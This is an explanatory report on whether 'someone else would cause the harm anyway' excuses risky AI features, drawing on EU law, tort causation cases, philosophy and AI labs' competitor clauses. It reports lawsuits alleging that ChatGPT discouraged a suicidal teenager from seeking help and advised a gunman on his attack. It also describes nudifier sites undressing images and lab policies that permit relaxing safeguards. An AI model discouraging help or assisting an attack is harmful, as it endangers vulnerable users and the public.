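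Loose magnets were available from other sources throughout this period, so calls to poison centres should have changed little if families had simply switched to those. The timing supports the view that a popular, easily bought product adds harm even when its essential component is available elsewhere. But there was no comparison group, calls are voluntary, the records include weaker magnets, and publicity about the danger may have encouraged more parents to call. Because the fall began before the 2014 rule, it is evidence about withdrawing the sets in general rather than about that rule.

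In 2022 the CPSC issued a new rule covering loose or separable magnets in products for amusement, jewellery, mental stimulation or stress relief, and again required them to be weak or too large to swallow. Because the rule covers several kinds of product, it is harder for sellers to avoid it by describing the same magnets differently. It exempts products sold only to schools, researchers or industry for their work, which addresses part of the court's objection about useful purposes. A regulator could similarly restrict the consumer version of an AI feature while allowing controlled professional access.

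### What the largest platforms must assess

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes additional duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks to society that arise from the design, operation or use of their services. These include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children or to people's mental well-being. The platforms must do this every year and before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

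Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. A platform can breach one article without breaching the other. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes preliminary findings from November 2026 in which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, accused TikTok of both inadequately assessing its recommendation feed and failing to reduce the risk.

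Article 34 requires a platform to examine its own service, so pointing out that other websites have the same problem is not enough. According to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), when the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu, it objected, among other things, that the company had relied on general information about online commerce instead of examining its own service. The Commission wanted to know, for example, whether Temu's recommendations promoted illegal products. For an AI feature, the equivalent would be to examine what its interface and defaults add to the risk.

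Substitutes may matter more when a platform chooses its safeguards, because a measure that only moves harm elsewhere is not very effective. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's independent auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Although an auditor's opinion does not settle the law, this one suggests that a company needs strong evidence of displacement before it can use it as a reason to leave out a safeguard.

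### The case against X

The European Commission opened its case over Grok's image editing on 26 January 2026, after the surge of sexualised images on X. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also investigating whether X prepared a special risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before deploying functions with a critical impact on X's risks.

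That second obligation is especially relevant to product launches. X could breach it even if every user who made an image would otherwise have used another tool, because it requires X to examine the risk in advance. A low estimate of marginal risk might help X argue that the functions were not likely to have a critical impact. But X would need to have made a serious estimate and to explain the effects of free access and public replies.

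The timing is open to some dispute. Users could edit pictures through a menu months before X added its visible button, so X could argue that no single step was critical enough to require an assessment.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way. In one of the reports, X also classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered the controls adequate.

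In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI features can make synthetic intimate images cheaper to produce. According to Scott and Jahangir, however, it treats this mostly as a risk from material that people make elsewhere rather than specifically on X. Reviewers need nearly the opposite emphasis, because a company knows the most about its own tools and has the most control over them.

The investigation was still open in early December 2026. It is separate from the case in which the Commission fined X €120 million in 2025. According to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in that case in July 2026. If the Commission issues preliminary findings on Grok, X can see the file and reply before a final decision. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

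Such cases can take years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), on scam advertisements, came on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings. A feature can gain millions of users, cause a scandal and disappear in that time, so most prevention has to happen in the assessment before launch.

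### Europe's ban on undressing systems

The DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, so they do not reach most undressing tools. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, find that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the legislation, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen "a lacuna in the law". Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. That objection is persuasive for X, which already had to assess its risks, but much less so for small sites that never had that obligation.

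Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A separate prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added both prohibitions to the Act.

A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make this material. A provider of a general image editor also breaks it if prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". The outcome counts only if it is possible without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent prohibited output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider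 must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

This wording closely follows the difference between a capability and a feature. Developers may still build models that are able to make such images. When deciding whether the output is foreseeable, authorities can consider the system's "user-facing functionalities" as well as its training and capabilities. An image editor with a prominent button and no filter could therefore break the rule even if a laboratory could lawfully develop the same model.

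The prohibition has no exception for pictures that people can also make with another tool. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, excludes some information that is already public. Other products do affect which safeguards count as adequate. Under the explanation accompanying the prohibition, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider therefore gains nothing by pointing to a careless rival, and a rival's better filter may raise the standard the provider has to meet.

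The rule is narrower than the public debate might suggest. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the bikini edits that researchers counted on X would probably fall outside it, as would most of the humiliating fakes in the photo-app example. A company could comply with the ban and still have a serious problem under the DSA, which requires it to assess a much broader range of risks.

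The Act's ban on using such systems applies only to deployers, a term that excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A deployer breaks the rule by using any system, even a lawful one, to make the prohibited material on purpose, but not by producing it accidentally. A private individual who makes it on purpose may still break other laws, including criminal law. Unlike deployers, providers must plan for other people's misuse.

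### The first day of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports the same result and adds that the one unavailable site operated under Estonian law.

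Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the person in the picture did not exist, the test cannot prove that the sites would make illegal images of real people. But the main safeguard Mantzarlis found was asking users to confirm that they had consent, which does little to stop someone willing to lie.

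Results from the first morning of the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps are weak evidence of how well it will work after a year. The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

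Applying product-safety rules to the underlying models will be harder. The Next Web reports that an AI Forensics audit of Spaces, small applications that users run on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, found that only 3 percent moderated their output. If authorities close one website, somebody can put a new interface on the same model. For this reason, the researchers in Mantzarlis's report also looked at the companies that supply the sites with hosting and other services.

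A regulator can act against all of these sites, so it can achieve much more than one company that holds back while the others survive. Suppose ten sites each make 10,000 pictures a month, and closing one sends 90 percent of its activity to the other nine. The monthly total falls from 100,000 to 99,000, so each operator can truthfully say it adds only 1,000. If authorities close all ten and half the activity moves to obscure sites or downloaded models, the total falls to 50,000. A rule that excused each site because of the other nine would give up most of that reduction.

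### Four rules compared

| Rule | How existing substitutes count | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US tobacco standard | For or against the product, depending on whether users would otherwise choose something more or less harmful | The company, before sale |
| US consumer-product law, as applied to magnets | Indirectly, through the public's need for the product and the injuries a rule would prevent | The regulator, before it imposes a rule |
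| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | No excuse for failing to assess a service's own risks, but possibly relevant to which safeguards are effective | The platform, every year and before critical launches |
| AI Act ban | No excuse for the provider, though better safeguards elsewhere can raise the standard | The authority must establish a breach, but the provider needs evidence that its safeguards work |

The same estimate can therefore be useful to one regulator and almost irrelevant to another. If the photo app's company found that its button added only 1,000 fakes a year, that figure would matter under a test like the tobacco standard, but under the AI Act it would not excuse a button that readily produced intimate images of real people. The company's reviewers should check for such prohibitions before they spend months measuring displacement, because no result could make a prohibited launch lawful.

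## Assigning responsibility when the harm would have happened anyway

When an injured person sues over a feature, the company may reply that the harm would have happened anyway. Judges were answering this argument long before AI systems existed.

### Two fires and one house

Courts normally start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without that conduct. Like marginal risk, the test is a comparison with a baseline, but it concerns one past event rather than an expected number of future ones.

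The but-for test fails when harm is overdetermined, meaning that several actors each do enough to cause it. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. Under the test, neither person caused the loss, because the house would still have burned down without that person's fire. The owner gets nothing, but would have won easily if just one of them had been careless.

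Courts have rejected this result. In Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927), sparks from a locomotive had started one of two fires that joined and destroyed the claimant's timber, and nobody knew who had started the other. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the railway pay for the whole loss, but suggested that it might have decided differently if the other fire had been much larger or had started naturally. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law for judges, now states a broader rule of multiple sufficient causes. Under this rule, each act that would have caused the harm by itself at the time counts as a cause, even if the other was innocent.

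The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. In the railway case, one such set consists of the railway's fire, the dry timber and the wind, without the other fire. These conditions are together sufficient for the loss, but would not be if the railway's fire were removed, so the railway's fire is a cause.

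Wright's test also works when no one did enough to cause the harm alone. In one of his examples, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to do the damage. The damage would have happened without any one of them, because the other six released more than enough. But each unit was a necessary part of some set of five that was enough to do the damage, so all seven defendants are causes. One objection is that the test could make almost anybody a cause of almost anything, so the American Law Institute excludes trivial contributions to such a set.

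For AI, the important word in Wright's definition is "actual". Suppose a pupil uses the photo app's button to make a humiliating fake of a classmate, and a free online program could have done the same. The pupil never opened that program, so it is more like a fire that nobody lit than like the second fire, and it was not among the conditions that produced the fake.

Courts can still reduce damages when the victim would have been harmed anyway. In Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed one of the company's live wires and died from the shock. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire reasoned that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the company had shortened his life very little and owed nothing for that loss. The maker of a photo app could similarly argue that a victim lost little because the pupil would have made the same fake elsewhere an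 hour later. But the boy had already begun to fall, which is much stronger evidence of what would have happened next than the existence of a free program.

### What a victim would have to prove

A court might not adopt Wright's test. If the company's fault was launching without a filter, a judge may instead ask whether this fake would have existed if the company had installed one. The victim normally has to show that it probably would not have existed.

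That can leave every victim without compensation. In the earlier illustration, people make 4,000 fakes a year with the button, and 3,000 of those would have existed without it. Suppose a filter would have stopped only the other 1,000. If the victims have only these totals as evidence, each can show just a 25 percent chance of being among the 1,000. Each therefore loses, even though the company's failure to install a filter certainly harmed 1,000 people.

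If each fake does $1,000 worth of harm, the button adds $1 million of harm a year. A court that held the company responsible for every fake made with the button would charge it $4 million. A court that awarded each victim a quarter of the loss would charge exactly $1 million, but it would underpay victims a filter would have spared and pay others for harm they would have suffered anyway. Evidence about the individual pupil who made a fake can improve on these averages. A pupil who already had the free program installed was probably an existing misuser, while one who owned only a phone probably was not.

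British courts relaxed the but-for test for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. This ruling went further than the older rule of material contribution, which requires a claimant to show that the defendant's dust made the illness worse. In Barker v Corus (2006), the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma the same year.

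The Fairchild exception is narrow. In Wilsher v Essex (1988), a premature baby's blindness had five possible causes, one of them a hospital's negligence, and the House of Lords refused to presume that the hospital was responsible. A person whose mental health declined while using several chatbots could face a similar difficulty, because illness, family trouble or another website might also explain the decline.

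Williams and colleagues apply the asbestos analogy to AI companies. They imagine a worker employed at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each company could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. This differs from Fairchild, where no one could tell which exposure had caused the disease. Wright's test supports holding all five liable directly, because each mine's exposure is a necessary part of some pair that is enough to cause the disease. Williams and colleagues suggest that intimate images of one person, made with the help of several models, could be an AI equivalent.

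American courts have another remedy for victims who cannot identify the maker of a product. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken years earlier to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had sold the drug under the same formula, and she could not find out which one had supplied her mother's. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have supplied the drug her mother took.

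| Situation | Most useful rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The victim knows which tool made the fake, but the pupil could have used another | Wright's test | The court may ask whether a filter would have prevented this fake |
| One tool made the fake and another made twenty variations | Multiple sufficient causes or material contribution | Deciding whether either contribution was trivial |
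| A user's health declined during conversations with several chatbots | Material contribution or, at a stretch, Fairchild | Other possible causes, and differences between the chatbots |
| Any of ten websites running the same open-weight model could have made the picture | Market share | Finding the operators and estimating their shares |

Fairchild and Sindell therefore help a victim less against a large AI provider than their facts might suggest, because they deal with an unknown source and a provider's logs will usually show which system produced the output. The dispute is more likely to be about what the user would have done without that output, and Wright's approach helps the victim most on that question.

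Strict liability would not avoid the dispute over causation. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes growing interest in making AI companies pay for harm even when they were not negligent, as a tiger's owner must in many jurisdictions. But a claimant would still have to show that the company's product caused the harm.

### When every competitor is equally careless

A company may also point out that its rivals launched the same feature without a filter. This argument concerns fault rather than causation. American courts have rejected its strongest form, that common practice is a complete defense, since The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers, but the court held the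 tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Industry custom remains evidence of what is practicable and what people in the business consider necessary, but it is not conclusive. A company that installs a protection and later removes it because a competitor has none may be in a worse position than one that never had it. As Williams and colleagues point out, the company can hardly call the risk unforeseeable after acting to prevent it.

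Many American courts require claimants who allege a design defect to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk and without which the product was not reasonably safe. California gives claimants more room by letting them argue that the product was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or show that its design caused the injury and leave the maker to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

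This compares the product with a safer version of itself. For the photo app, the safer version might have the button off by default or limit it to a user's own pictures. A competitor's product that already has such a setting can help the victim by showing that the change is feasible, but the lack of one in other products doesn't show that the change was impossible.

Lemmon v. Snap (2021) concerned a single feature, Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed the phone's speed over a picture. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100 miles an hour and that Snap knew or should have known this. The filter added very little capability, since a passenger could always have photographed the speedometer,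 but the parents claimed that it gave users a reason to speed.

The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many claims over what their users publish. An appeals court reversed because the parents were suing Snap over its product's design rather than over anything a user had published. The appeals court did not find that the filter had caused the crash. In Maynard v. Snapchat (2022), another case about the Speed Filter, the Supreme Court of Georgia held that a maker's duty to design with reasonable care can extend to foreseeable misuse.

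### Availability as a defence in the cases against OpenAI

Courts are now considering similar arguments about chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under strict liability and negligence. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, chat logs in the lawsuit showed that the model discouraged him from seeking mental health help.

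In its reply of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. PC Gamer reports that the company also pointed to suicidal thoughts he had before using ChatGPT and to information about suicide he had sought from other sources. Both points suggest that he might have died even without using ChatGPT. The availability of information elsewhere is relevant to the charge that ChatGPT gave him facts, but it is a much weaker answer to the charge that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting help, because a web page with the same facts would not have replied to him when he considered telling someone.

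The Raine case has become part of a larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered several suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the claimants' lead lawyers by August. These procedural steps did not address causation. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December.

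OpenAI made the availability argument more directly after the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued the company in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman on the time, place and weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Fortune, 2026).

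The reply is stronger if the gunman asked isolated questions that any search engine would have answered. If ChatGPT combined the answers into advice for a particular attack, public sources may not have been an equivalent substitute, even if every fact was online. A court would need the conversations and evidence of what the gunman had looked up elsewhere to tell which happened.

That was a statement to the press. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI could win on one of these grounds without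 the court deciding whether the information was available elsewhere.

Some claimants avoid singling out one developer. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks the court to restrain the companies and does not seek damages for a particular injury. None of the five can defeat such a request just by arguing that the other four would have caused the harm anyway, though they could still make that argument about developers outside the case.

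### "If I do not, someone else will"

Philosophers have examined the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway without having to decide who pays damages. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that someone equally capable would otherwise take it.

Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he cannot reply that the work is wrong whatever difference it makes. Instead, he looks for consequences that the scientist has overlooked. For example, refusing might encourage others to refuse, and accepting might make the work seem more respectable. He is wary of people who refuse only to keep a clear conscience, because they may be putting it ahead of other people's welfare. If all the side effects are negligible, his approach gives the scientist little reason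 to refuse.

Glover is much less forgiving when many people each do a small part of the harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a harmful feature in a hundred small updates is still responsible for the harm.

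In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off than he would have been anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group that does the harm, which here includes both gunmen but no bystanders, is the smallest one whose members would have prevented it had they all acted differently.

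Parfit also rejects the opposite mistake of crediting each member of a group with an equal share of the result and using that share to decide what to do. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people alone elsewhere while a fifth person takes your place. You should leave, because then all 110 people live. Counting shares would wrongly favor staying, since it would credit you with 25 lives if you stayed and ten if you left.

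These arguments don't simply excuse a company or simply require it to hold back. The rescuer may rely on a replacement because the replacement will save the miners, whereas a company that relies on a replacement is relying on somebody else to do harm. If the company can persuade its competitors to hold back too, Parfit's group test gives it a strong reason to do so. If it can't, staying out of the market may deprive its customers of something useful without protecting anyone. However, companies have an interest in believing that they can't persuade their competitors.

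### Three dangerous developers

The LessWrong writer who attacked marginal risk for justifying unacceptable risk-taking similarly argues that if a careless laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, discovering a second careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The writer says developers should coordinate to avoid such risks, and that habitually judging each risk separately makes this harder.

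The writer also roughly estimated that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total, which is still intolerable if the danger is human extinction. A commenter replied that the marginal risk can be far smaller, using the three-developer example described earlier. In the full version, each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 90 percent chance of failing to make it safe. The first system decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from following. The total risk is therefore the chance that at least one developer builds such a system, multiplied by 0.9.

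| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Risk of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points of risk, while an equal share of the total would be 29.76. The total risk is 31 times the marginal risk, although there are only three developers. The writer accepted the correction and agreed to edit the post, noting that the rough calculation works better when risks are small. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of building the system instead of 80 percent, the third would add 0.88 points and an equal share would be 0.89.

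The correction strengthens the writer's moral complaint. The three developers' marginal risks add up to only 8.64 points out of 89.28, and nobody is held responsible for the rest. Assigning responsibility by the order in which the developers started doesn't help, because one would get 72 points and another 2.88 for identical conduct.

The result also depends heavily on the third developer being no safer than the others. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of making its system safe, compared with 10 percent for its rivals, and each is equally likely to finish first. The total risk is then about 76 percent, roughly ten points lower than with the two rivals alone. A chance of only about 19 percent would leave the risk unchanged. Some people defend working at a leading AI company in this way, but their argument depends on a developer's own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals, and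 it assumes that a third competitor does not make the other two hurry.

A developer deciding alone whether to withdraw needs the marginal figure, if it has good reason to think the others will carry on. A government that could stop all three needs the total of 89.28 points, since that is what it could prevent. The equal share of 29.76 would be a reasonable way to divide the cost of insurance or compensation among three equally careless companies, though it is not the effect of anybody's decision.

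For the same reason, the photo app's company needs more than one number. The marginal risk of 1,000 fakes a year measures what launching the button would change. But people would make 4,000 fakes with the button, and the victim of each one could reasonably expect the company to take the picture down and explain why it launched the button without a filter.

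## Deciding whether to match a less careful competitor

The photo app's company may have to reconsider its safeguards after launch. Suppose its button has a filter against humiliating edits, and a rival then releases an equally good button without one. People who want to make fakes can now use the rival's app, so the filter seems to prevent less harm, and some managers want to remove it. Several leading AI developers have planned for a similar situation in their safety frameworks.

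### What the clauses allow

Williams and colleagues surveyed the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors'. Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

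In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that applies if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stricter. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

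Google DeepMind's version of September 2025 mainly concerns security against theft. The company may protect a model less strictly if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security. This is reasonable if anyone can download an equally capable model, because a thief would gain little, but much less so if the public model runs only on its developer's servers, because stolen weights come without the developer's filters or monitoring. An earlier version went further and let Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols depend on what other developers did.

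Meta's comparison comes at an earlier stage, when it decides how dangerous a model is. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this test has the same flaw as the but-for test in the case of the two fires. If two companies released models that could each enable the same catastrophe, neither model would be critical, because the catastrophe could occur without it. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Meta also has lower thresholds based on uplift, which such a model could still reach.

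| Company and version | What a rival's model can affect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires | Confirmed facts, no meaningful rise in total risk, public notice, safeguards stricter than the rival's |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | The safeguards Anthropic requires | Only a small increase in risk from Anthropic, public acknowledgement of the total risk, pressure on the US government to act |
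| Anthropic, July 2026 | The decision to go ahead | Published reasoning and, if the comparison is important, approval from two governing bodies |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security against theft | Similar public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | The catastrophe could occur without Meta's model |

The Google DeepMind and Meta entries describe the policy versions compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). OpenAI's clause may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

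Some developers use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current one to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's similar threshold assumes a world without generative AI. A rival's release cannot make an OpenAI model look harmless under this threshold, but it can lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards. This is better than using a current baseline for both decisions, because the company still has to acknowledge the danger.

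### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, took the opposite approach and measured a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could relax its requirements if society's defences improved, but not because another company had released a dangerous language model, since counting such models could start a race to the bottom. Williams and colleagues describe one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would have consulted governments first.

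In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, even if that developer's model did not exist yet. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

The February 2026 rewrite went further. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not have adequate protections in place in time. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own if others don't. Semafor cites an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

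The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

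Anthropic also promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, in two situations until it can make a strong case for safety. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match or exceed. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

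Neither Anthropic's record of policy changes nor OpenAI's August 2026 account of its safeguards mentions using a competitor clause. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". But a company that can rewrite its policy has little need to use a competitor clause. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause because of what competitors might do, without having to prove anything about a particular rival's model.

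### The argument for matching

Safeguards cost money even when they change no outcome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If misusers move to another model, a developer might do more good by spending that money on safety research that everyone can use. Anthropic says that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

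This argument is strongest when strict safeguards drive ordinary customers to a more dangerous product. Suppose the photo app has 20 million users and its filter also reduces accidental humiliating edits from 100 to 10 per million users a year. The rival's app causes 100 per million. Even if one million users switch to the rival because the filter annoys them, the 20 million people will suffer 290 accidents a year (19 × 10 + 1 × 100), compared with 2,000 if the company removes the filter to keep those users.

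A weaker filter is easier to defend. If it allows 50 accidents per million users and nobody leaves, the total is 1,000. That is worse than the strict filter's 290, but the weaker filter would be the better choice if the strict one would drive away more than about 8.9 million users. Before citing competition as a reason to relax its filter, the company should therefore estimate how many users would leave, which it can do with surveys or a trial.

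Williams and colleagues point out that strict safeguards can also attract customers, partners and staff. Some recent evidence suggests that caution need not be ruinous. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next leading model by six weeks to develop new protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is evidence against the assumption that investors punish every delay, though it doesn't show how many customers will switch during this one.

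### What the company has to prove

To show that relaxing its safeguards is harmless, a company must establish that the rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. If the company is 80 percent sure of each claim, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent (0.8³).

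A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities may relax its safeguards because it wrongly believes the same danger already exists elsewhere. Joint testing can reduce this problem, and Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations. Governments can also compare models, but they may conclude that similar capabilities call for equal caution, whereas a competitor clause can allow a company to relax its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because they had found capabilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

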